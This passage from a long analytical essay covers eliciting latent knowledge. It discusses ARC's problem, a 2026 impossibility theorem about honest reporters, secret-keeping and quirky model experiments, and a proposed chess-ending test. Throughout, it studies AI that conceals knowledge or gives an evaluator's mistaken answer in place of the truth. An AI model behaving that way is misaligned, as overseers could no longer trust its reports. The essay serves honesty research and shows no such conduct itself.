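There is a good case for the change in meaning. Because ARC never defined "knows", researchers had to choose a narrower problem before they could run experiments. Once they had built models with known secrets, they could compare methods and publish the models for others to use. They could also find and correct their own mistakes by experiment, which isn't possible with an argument about an imagined Bayes net. For example, researchers noticed that the Taboo models were contaminated, fixed the fault, and got less flattering results.

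The narrower problem also matters for its own sake, because a model that conceals what it is doing is dangerous even if its concepts match ours. Christiano also argued that eliciting knowledge would be very valuable even if it worked only in the most "straightforward" cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows.

The argument against this change in meaning is that ARC's problem seemed important because it would remain when people could no longer check an AI's answers. A paper that opens with that worry and then reports 85% accuracy on questions with known answers gives the impression of progress on that problem. Even the straightforward cases Christiano had in mind included the vault, where training can produce a reporter that repeats human mistakes, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a model that won't say "gold".

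The newer problem has a difficulty that ARC's lacks, though. A secret-keeping model has been trained to conceal what it knows, and a better-trained one could be very hard to read, whereas ARC's predictor isn't trained to hide anything. The newer problem is therefore not simply an easier version of the old one. A method could succeed at either and fail at the other, which makes the shared name more misleading than it would be if the experiments were just a first step towards ARC's goal.

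The charge of borrowed importance fits some papers much better than others. Burns and colleagues said plainly that they weren't attempting the worst case, and the October paper on secret knowledge avoids the confusion by using a different name. The charge fits *MechELK* most clearly in this sample, because *MechELK* presents its method as useful for detecting deceptive AI even though the method needs the right answer to run. Dietz and colleagues fall in between. They claim too much for their headline figure, but they ask whether their persona is only simulating an outside reviewer, which is the question ARC most wanted people to ask.

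## The 2026 impossibility theorem

Dietz and colleagues chose their training data to discourage the honest persona from imitating an outside reviewer. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward, Rapoport, Everitt and Richens argued in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that correct feedback alone can't guarantee an honest AI if whoever gives the feedback would be wrong in some situations.

The proof is short, and much of the paper defines terms that the 2021 report left informal. Christiano and colleagues had listed the definition of "honesty" among the problems they weren't working on.

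### A weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets (like the one inside the report's imagined predictor) with three kinds of variables. Chance variables are facts about the world, decision variables are the agent's choices, and utility variables are its rewards. The diagram gives the probabilities for everything except the decisions, which depend on the agent's policy.

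One of their examples is an AI that reports the weather. The developers see certain measurements but not whether the sun is shining, so the measurements are observable variables and sunshine is latent for the developers, even if the AI knows about it. The reward can depend only on what the developers see, so they can reward a report that fits the measurements but can't directly reward one that matches the actual weather. If somebody puts a lamp next to the light sensor on a cloudy day, a reward based on the sensor favours the answer "sunny".

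Adding the lamp changes how one variable depends on the others. The paper calls such a change an intervention, and the resulting situation a distribution. An agent is a rule that gives a policy for every distribution. It is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy for each one is optimal.

A training strategy consists of a reward that uses only observable variables, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent. The data include the agent's policies, the developers' observations and the rewards the agent received, but not the agent's internals. A strategy solves ELK if it produces a robustly capable agent that answers questions honestly, including questions about latent variables.

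### Honest mistakes

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. To separate the two, Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the real world and another, *A*, for what the agent believes. The answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every other possible answer *ŷ*,

*P*ᴬ(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ *P*ᴬ(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the agent observes).

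They illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with two football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and calls offside when they are wrong. He is honest but not truthful, and nobody with his information could have done better. The other has perfect linesmen but believes they have been bribed, so he overrules their correct report and disallows a good goal. He is honest too, but his mistake comes from his false picture of the world. A referee could also be truthful without being honest if he made a call he thought was wrong but was actually right.

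This definition is stricter than the one in the 2021 report, under which an answer is dishonest only if the AI unambiguously knows that another answer is better. If an AI thinks there is a 51% chance that the diamond is in the vault and answers that it is gone, it is dishonest by the new definition but probably not by the old one. The honest answer, "it's there", wouldn't help the owner much either, because it leaves out the 49% chance of a theft. Friedl and colleagues chose single answers over probabilities partly because language models mostly make plain assertions.

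### When rewarding truth rewards honesty

The paper's positive result is that an agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones when its observations determine the right answer with certainty and the agent is capable enough. The paper measures capability by regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best policy.

The argument relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. In almost all environments of a certain type, if an agent's regret is at most *δ* under a wide range of changes to the environment, the errors in its beliefs are at most proportional to *δ*. So if the observations make the true answer certain, the agent gives that answer a probability of at least 1 − *Cδ* for some constant *C*. If *C* = 20, for example, an agent with regret below 0.025 gives the true answer a probability above one half. Its best guess is then correct, so an honest answer is also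 true.

Rewarding true answers can also encourage honesty in less capable agents. If a referee earns money for each call that an infallible video check confirms, he can expect to earn the most by calling what he thinks most likely, even if he is badly informed.

ELK requires more than a reward that makes honesty the best policy during training, because developers want an AI that still answers honestly afterward, when an honest answer may bring no reward. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, by contrast, honest bidding is the best policy because the auctioneer really hands over the object.

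### If the evaluator makes mistakes

Friedl and colleagues model fallible feedback by adding an evaluator to the diagram. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's answer is an evaluation simulator. This term is broader than "human simulator" because the evaluator could also be a program or another AI.

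One theorem shows that if the developers make mistakes that agents can learn to predict, *every* robustly capable agent is dishonest. For example, if the developers always label lamp days "sunny", an agent that knows about the lamp earns more by repeating their mistake. If they instead mislabel 2% of days at random, the true answer is still the best guess at their label.

In the theorem, even rare labelling errors matter, because a robustly capable agent has to answer optimally in every case that can occur. ARC had expected sufficiently rare errors to do little harm. Real training is less exact than the theorem, and the large models in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments copied only some of their supervisors' mistakes.

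The proof of this theorem also needs assumptions that the theorem doesn't state. It uses the positive result to show that the agent doesn't believe its own answer, and that result requires that the agent be capable under many changes to the environment and that the observations determine the truth. An agent that is capable only in training might share the evaluator's mistake and believe its wrong answer.

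### The proof for perfect feedback

The main theorem assumes an evaluator that is always right in training but wrong on at least one other distribution. It also assumes that the training strategy is "indifferent" between robustly capable agents, meaning that it could produce any of them as far as the developers know. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

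In the paper's example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. Later, the AI has to judge code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Consider two goals, giving the true answer and giving the engineer's answer.
2. The engineer is always right in training, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. Take an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere and has an accurate picture of the world. In training, its answers are also the best ones for the first goal, so it counts as robustly capable.
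4. The strategy could produce any robustly capable agent, so it could produce this one.
5. On the code with the subtle bug, this agent answers "correct", because the engineer would. It has the knowledge to do better, so the answer is dishonest.

Most of these steps come from a more general lemma about any two goals that agree in training and diverge later. The lemma requires the second goal to lead to very bad results by the standard of the first. If the evaluator is wrong in only one case in a million, some distribution has to make such cases common. The SmartVault's search over plans could produce such a distribution.

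Training rewards the model for matching the evaluator, which is exactly what the simulator does. Christiano and colleagues made a similar point in 2021, calling the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

### How much is impossible?

Given the definitions, the theorem follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference. If training could produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, and a simulator performs perfectly in training, then training could produce a simulator. Alexander made the same point informally in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, writing that the AI has "no reason to prefer" the truth to what the questioner thinks is true.

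In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. The theorem doesn't quite establish this, because a strategy can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent. For example, an algorithm might change an agent only when it gives a wrong answer. If the initial agent is capable and already honest, the algorithm leaves it unchanged, so the result is certain to be honest. The developers would still need some other reason to believe that the initial agent was honest, so the broader claim is more convincing as a claim about what developers can be certain of than as one about what training will produce.

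The phrase "with certainty" also makes this a worst-case result. A strategy that produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 would still fall short of certainty, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often a real strategy would fail. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested ways to make lying models more honest. Of those it tested, the best were fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and prompts that encourage honesty. The theorem doesn't rule out such methods working well, though models that lie on questions with known answers are a different problem from an evaluation simulator.

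Methods that use a model's internals can avoid the assumption of indifference. The case against penalties on complexity, computation time or late variables is still the Alignment Research Center's own counterexamples, along with the scrambled simulator, since the theorem doesn't show that these penalties fail. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a network, to provide feedback during training.

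It is less clear whether the theorem applies to ARC's consistency checks. They use only a reporter's answers, but they can compare them on scenes that people can't label correctly. The theorem assumes an evaluator that is right throughout training, so it doesn't directly cover a strategy that also trains on such scenes.

The theorem covers a large family of strategies that ARC had to defeat one at a time. A better-informed operator, or a person with AI assistants, is a better evaluator. Perfect labels still aren't enough if that evaluator goes wrong on some distribution and nothing else favours honesty. ARC had already concluded that labels alone wouldn't work, so the theorem mainly generalises that conclusion and makes its conditions explicit.

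### What it assumes about belief

Friedl and colleagues treat an agent's beliefs as a causal model, without attributing a mind or consciousness to the agent. They cite *General agents contain world models* (2025), among other work, for the view that robustly capable agents represent the world, whether explicitly or implicitly. Treating beliefs as a causal model gives "what the AI believes" a precise meaning in theory, but doesn't provide a way to extract that model from a real network. They accept that an AI's beliefs may themselves be latent for its developers.

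Robust capability is a demanding assumption. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) describes general agents as typically near-optimal only on certain critical steps of a task. If so, the positive result may not apply to them, because it requires an agent with an accurate model of the whole environment. The main theorem is less affected, because allowing a strategy to also produce agents that are only close to optimal in training would not rule out the evaluation simulator.

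The paper also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch, the difficulty ARC considered central. This assumption partly strengthens the impossibility result, because it shows that the two reporters can tie even when the AI shares our concepts. But it also means that the paper's definition of honesty doesn't cover the hardest cases. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in your model of the world, and leave this to future work. They also consider only questions about the values of variables, not about what causes what.

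A related paper, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), uses only an agent's past behaviour to derive bounds on how it will behave in new environments, given that it is guided by a world model. Whether the bounds apply depends on the goals the agent might have learned. According to Friedl and colleagues, they cover only mistaken goals that stay statistically correlated with the intended one. An evaluator's approval may not stay correlated with the truth once a search selects plans for winning approval.

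### An objection that came first

Ward had not posted about the theorem on LessWrong by 21 June 2026, but an older argument on the forum applies to it quite directly. *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)*, a post about the CCS paper, argued that training an AI to report its beliefs would require a reward based on whether it was doing so, which nobody can measure. A commenter replied that a perfectly correct reward is not necessary for getting an honest reporter and may not be sufficient.

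The commenter reasons that reward strengthens some of a network's internal computations and weakens others, without necessarily making the network pursue reward. When actual rewards are rare, most updates in PPO, a common training algorithm, depend on the network's own estimates of future reward. Rewards that are usually correct might therefore strengthen a connection from what the network knows to what it answers, which could make the network honest despite some errors in the feedback.

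This is a good objection to applying the theorem about predictable mistakes to real networks, because that theorem covers only agents that exploit the reward perfectly. But the objection does not affect the main theorem, which gives a precise reason for the commenter's doubt that anyone could be confident that correct rewards are *sufficient*. Answering that doubt would require showing that training favours the honest connection over one that predicts the evaluator, which requires knowing more about training than which answers it rewards.

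## Can an experiment on current models tell a direct translator from a human simulator?

The impossibility theorem doesn't establish how often training would produce a human simulator. Friedl and colleagues end by asking for experiments, including studies of whether honesty learned on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Such experiments are difficult because a direct translator and a human simulator give different answers only on questions a person would get wrong, and the experimenter may not know the right answers to those either.

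### What the experiment needs

An experiment must meet the first four conditions below to distinguish the two reporters, and all five to capture the whole of ARC's problem.

1. **The model knows the fact.** Otherwise a wrong answer may be an honest mistake.
2. **A human evaluator would get it wrong.** The evaluator has to be confidently mistaken, like someone watching doctored footage. A simulator of a person who is merely unsure would sound unsure, which would itself be a warning.
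3. **The ground truth stays out of the reporter's training.** Researchers need the right answers to score the reporter, but ARC's developers wouldn't have them for the hard questions.
4. **Both reporters fit the training data equally well.** If the labels favour one of them, the experiment mostly shows that training follows its labels.
5. **The model's concepts don't match human ones.** This is the ontology mismatch that ARC considered central.

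It is hard to find questions that evaluators get wrong but researchers can still mark. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* calls experiments impractical in fields where experts struggle, because researchers could not measure progress there. It describes a workaround called sandwiching, in which an elicitation method can use only annotators who know less than the model, while experts who know more than the model mark the results.

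A weaker model can also serve as the annotator. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a good test model should keep its knowledge and withhold it only where this weaker overseer would also fail.

### How the main experiments score

| Experiment | Model knows | Evaluator is wrong | Truth kept out of training | Both reporters fit | Unfamiliar concepts |
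|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Partly | No | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Quirky models | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Measurement tampering | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak-to-strong training | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Secret-keeping models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

None of these experiments fully meets the first four conditions. CCS allows either reporter, but people could answer most of its test questions.

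Redwood's measurement-tampering data contain a real connection between the diamond and the sensor readings, but the evaluator is a set of sensors instead of a person with beliefs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* also points out that Redwood didn't use fine-tuning to give its models knowledge of the truth. A detector may therefore have failed partly because its model had too little of that knowledge.

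In weak-to-strong training, the small supervisor is a proper stand-in for a mistaken human, but its errors are in the training labels, so the labels reward the student for imitating it. A student that outperforms its supervisor anyway is more encouraging than one that does so when the labels reward imitation and truthful answers equally.

The secret-keeping models act on their secrets, which is good evidence that they know them. But nobody trains a reporter on an evaluator's mistaken answers, so a human simulator has no chance to appear.

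Some newer proposals still don't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts peer prediction, which scores a participant's answer using the other participants' answers, and presents it as resistant to deception. Several models could still agree because they all predict what the same people would say. To rule that out, researchers would have to test the method on questions those people get wrong.

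### Is Bob a human evaluator?

The quirky models are the hardest to score. They clearly contain the knowledge, since a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 measured on Alice's. Difference-in-means directions also affect the models' outputs far more than the directions found by logistic regression, so at least some of what the probes detect seems to affect the answer.

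Bob's mistakes are also ones that a hurried human annotator could make. He assumes that the largest city in a region is its capital, and uses a city's longitude to decide which hemisphere it is in. He accepts an answer to a science question if it appears in the accompanying passage. To judge whether one sentence contradicts another, he looks for words like "not" and "never", a shortcut that other researchers had found in a dataset written by people.

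However, the prompts in the datasets on capitals, hemispheres, populations and authors ask about Bob himself, in the form "Does Bob think that…?" If Bob believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that answers "yes" is correct about Bob's belief. In these datasets, Bob is more like a character in a story than an evaluator who has misled the model.

A more serious objection is that Bob doesn't play the evaluator's role. The evaluator in ARC's story labels the reporter's training data, but in the main quirky test the labels come from Alice, who is never wrong. If Alice stands for well-informed people, the probe may have learned what such people say, and it would fail as soon as they were wrong.

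One of the paper's own results gives this worry some empirical support. The researchers also trained probes to predict Bob's labels on his prompts, then tested them on Alice's prompts. Those probes didn't simply follow the model's output either, so they could still give Bob's answers while the model gave Alice's. The researchers take this, together with the result in the other direction, as evidence that the models represent knowledge independently of context. But it also suggests that a probe can still read a false answer when the model outputs a different one. If Bob's view can persist like this, the fact that Alice's persists is weaker evidence that a probe has found the truth. A defender could reply that some of Bob's rules are plain facts about the text, such as whether it contains "not", and that a probe could read those without representing Bob's opinion.

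A third character, Dana, would make the test much more informative. She judges small sums correctly, but on large ones she makes Bob's mistake of adding one to the first digit. Researchers would fine-tune a model on all three characters, train a probe only on Dana's small sums, and test it on her large ones. A probe for the truth and a probe for Dana's opinion would agree on every training example but disagree on the large sums where her mistake changed the answer.

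Dana would provide the mistaken evaluator and the tie that the present design lacks, but she would still be a character added by fine-tuning. The model would also be about to give her answer, so a failed probe might have learned either her opinion or the model's next word. The researchers could tell these apart by having the model answer correctly while Dana's opinion appeared elsewhere in the prompt.

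### Can experiments bear on the worst case?

The case for experiments can start from the 2021 report, in which Christiano and colleagues call it "prima facie plausible" that a reporter trained on easy scenes would answer honestly about hard ones, because translating what the predictor already understands may be the most natural way to answer. How often this happens in real networks is an empirical question.

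*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* suggests that honesty might come naturally because neural networks tend to fit simple functions earlier in training. If a pretrained model already has a clear concept of the truth, "give the true answer" may be a simpler explanation of the labels than any description of an evaluator's mistakes. The paper also notes that this can go wrong, because agreeing with the user is also a simple rule and can explain much of human feedback.

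In the paper's arithmetic experiment, the trained models approved more wrong sums when the researchers described a more easily swayed evaluator at test time, as a simulator of that evaluator would.

The opposing position is that these experiments can't address the problem ARC set, because success on one predictor doesn't exclude failure on another. Christiano and colleagues add that early successes could mislead. Real networks are messier than their examples, and they think messiness may change when a method fails without preventing the failure. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works on a tidy Bayes net only below 10⁹ parameters but might keep working on a messy network up to 10¹², so experiments on smaller messy networks would all succeed.

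An experimenter can reply that developers have to decide about the network they have, and that evidence from similar networks is better than none. A method can also be useful without being reliable everywhere. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* argues that a probe no more accurate than people or the model's own answers would still help if it made different mistakes, because disagreements would show where to look. ARC's side can answer that calling the networks similar assumes the point in dispute. People most need to question the models whose answers they can't check, and those models may differ from today's in ways that keep the results from carrying over.

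The worst-case side is right that successful tests don't provide the guarantee ARC wanted, but experiments still bear on the worst case because they can eliminate candidate solutions. ARC rejects a method when someone can describe a plausible failure, and a failure in a real network is at least plausible. Christiano and colleagues expect to need experiments once a method survives the simple cases they can think of.

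### Refuting a method and certifying one

The experiments on quirky models include some good examples of refutation. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth, so a high score on Alice's questions doesn't make a probe trustworthy on Bob's. Testing CCS with only one prompt wording per dataset would also have greatly overstated its performance. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the performance gap in that test, but about −1%, slightly worse than the floor, with ten or more wordings. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83% with the same change.

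A failure of this kind counts against a method only if the model had the knowledge, as the quirky models do.

Certifying a method takes far more evidence. Suppose researchers train a reporter 30 times from different random starting points, and it is honest every time. If training produced a dishonest reporter in 10% of runs, they would see this result only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so they can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 10%. They would need about 300 honest runs to be as confident that it is below 1%.

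Even then, the estimate applies only to that network, that training data and that kind of question. More runs would make it more precise, but they wouldn't show whether it holds for a larger network or for questions chosen to fool the reporter. Applying it to those cases requires an argument that they resemble the original one in the ways that affect honesty. ARC's counterexamples could contribute to a theory of what those ways are.

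### A test with chess endings

Chess would suit a more demanding test. The best programs are far stronger than any human player. For positions with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings, computers have also worked out the result of perfect play and stored it in tables. A machine can therefore look up the exact answer to "Does White win with best play?" for these positions, and club players often get it wrong.

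The evaluator and the network would see the same board, so the network's only advantage would be working out what follows from it. Friedl and colleagues describe a similar situation in which a drone sends its owner raw laser measurements. The owner gets the same data as the drone but can't interpret it, while the drone can infer the size and shape of nearby objects.

The experiment would have four steps:

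1. Train a network both to choose good moves and to predict how club players judge positions.
2. Show a panel of club players many endings, giving them a minute for each, and keep the ones on which they confidently agree.
3. Train a reporter to give the panel's answers by reading the network's activations.
4. Test it on endings where the panel is confidently wrong and the network knows better.

The first step has to include predicting human judgements, because a network that had only learned to play chess would have no particular reason to model club players. The reporter would then have to build a human simulator from scratch, so an honest result would be unsurprising. A network trained on both tasks has both the truth and the human view available, which is what Burns expected of a very capable language model.

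To show that the network knows a position is won, the researchers could have it play on without looking ahead, against a defender that uses the tables. They could also move a pawn by one square to turn the win into a draw, and check whether the network's play changes. Finally, they could alter the feature that the reporter reads and see whether the network starts to lose or draw won positions. This last test would come close to meeting ARC's sixth and seventh signs of knowledge, which require a feature that causes the model's success.

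A wrong answer wouldn't show that a reporter is a human simulator, because the reporter might have learned something cruder. One reporter in the table, for example, just counts pieces.

| Ending | True result | Panel's view | Direct translator | Human simulator | Piece counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: extra pawn, easy win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win |
| Training: extra bishop and pawn, textbook draw | Draw | Draw | Draw | Draw | Win |
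| Test: level pieces, hidden win | Win | Draw | Win | Draw | Draw |
| Test: extra piece, hidden draw | Draw | Win | Draw | Win | Win |

The human simulator and the piece counter make the same mistakes on the test endings, but they differ on the textbook draws. Most club players know that an extra bishop and pawn can't win if the pawn is on the edge of the board, the bishop can't control the square where it would promote, and the defending king is in the corner. If training includes enough of these endings, counting pieces no longer fits the labels.

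A problem with the second step is that the panel will sometimes be unanimously wrong about an ending it finds easy. If this happens in 50 of 10,000 training endings, those 50 labels would favour the human simulator. The researchers could use the tables to remove the 50 endings and restore the tie, but then the ground truth would have influenced the training data. It would be best to run both versions, because the cleaned one tests the tie that ARC cared about most, and the uncleaned one is closer to what a developer could do in a field that has no tables.

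The researchers could also vary how much the network learns about club players, from nothing to a great deal. ARC's counterexample to a complexity penalty depends on the human simulator being simpler than the direct translator. As the network gets better at predicting people, simulation should become easier to learn. The experiment would show whether reporters switch to it, and at what point.

A last test would imitate the SmartVault's search over plans. A program would search legal positions for ones that the reporter labels as wins but the tables list as draws. A reporter that is right about 99% of ordinary endings might still have errors that a search could find within minutes, and it would then be useless for screening plans.

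If the reporter followed the panel on the test endings, researchers would have a human simulator that nobody had trained for directly. They could study how it worked and test which of ARC's penalties removed it. If the reporter followed the truth instead, that would be fairly good evidence for natural honesty, because an easy alternative was available. Such a reporter might also have some practical use. Christiano and colleagues suggest in a footnote that even one reliable answer to a narrow question would help somewhat, since a developer could train a more general reporter that had to agree with it.

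### Concepts that people don't have

The chess test still lacks ontology mismatch, because "White wins" has the same meaning for the network, the panel and the tables. The network may reach its verdict using concepts that no player has, but it needs that verdict to choose moves, so it probably represents the verdict in a fairly accessible way. Formal mathematics would have a similar limitation. A proof checker can verify only statements already written in its language, so the question would have an agreed meaning before the experiment began.

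Christiano and colleagues describe ARC's hard cases as ones where a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals. In the worst of these, identifying the concept takes more complexity than the whole predictor, so a reporter could make up the structure that the researchers were looking for. If a simple linear probe can read a property, that property is probably not one of these cases.

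"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) says that language models might reason mostly in human concepts. It also says that some of their reasoning might be quite alien, and that models might become harder to understand as they pass human ability. It describes the optimistic stories as plausible but perhaps lacking in imagination, and says not enough was known to be confident.

Some later results are mildly encouraging. With the quirky models, probes recovered a larger share of the gap when the base model was more capable, although the largest had only 12 billion parameters. The 2025 paper on the geometry of truth also suggests that familiar concepts such as truth may become easier to read as models improve, at least on questions that people can answer. But in both studies the researchers chose the concept and supplied the labels. A model could represent truth more clearly while also coming to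 rely on ideas nobody had thought to look for, and neither study would detect those ideas.

Researchers could create an artificial mismatch between the predictor's concepts and the evaluator's by limiting what the evaluator sees. In a version of the report's Game of Life example, they could train a predictor on individual cells and replace the human evaluator with a second model that sees only how many cells are on in each large block. The predictor's concepts would then be unfamiliar to the evaluator but not to the researchers, who could still check the answers.

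The questions would need to be precise enough to have clear answers. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and someone asks whether miasma was present, it isn't clear what an honest AI should say. They wouldn't count a strange answer as a compelling failure, because the concept of miasma is too poor to make the question precise. In the Game of Life, a better question would be whether an object that people can track survived a collision.

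This design would test a mismatch between a fine description of the world and a coarse one, not the messy kind that worries ARC most. Experimenters could not build a messy mismatch into a test. They might come across one in a trained network, but it would be hard to recognise because the usual tools for looking inside networks start from concepts people already have.
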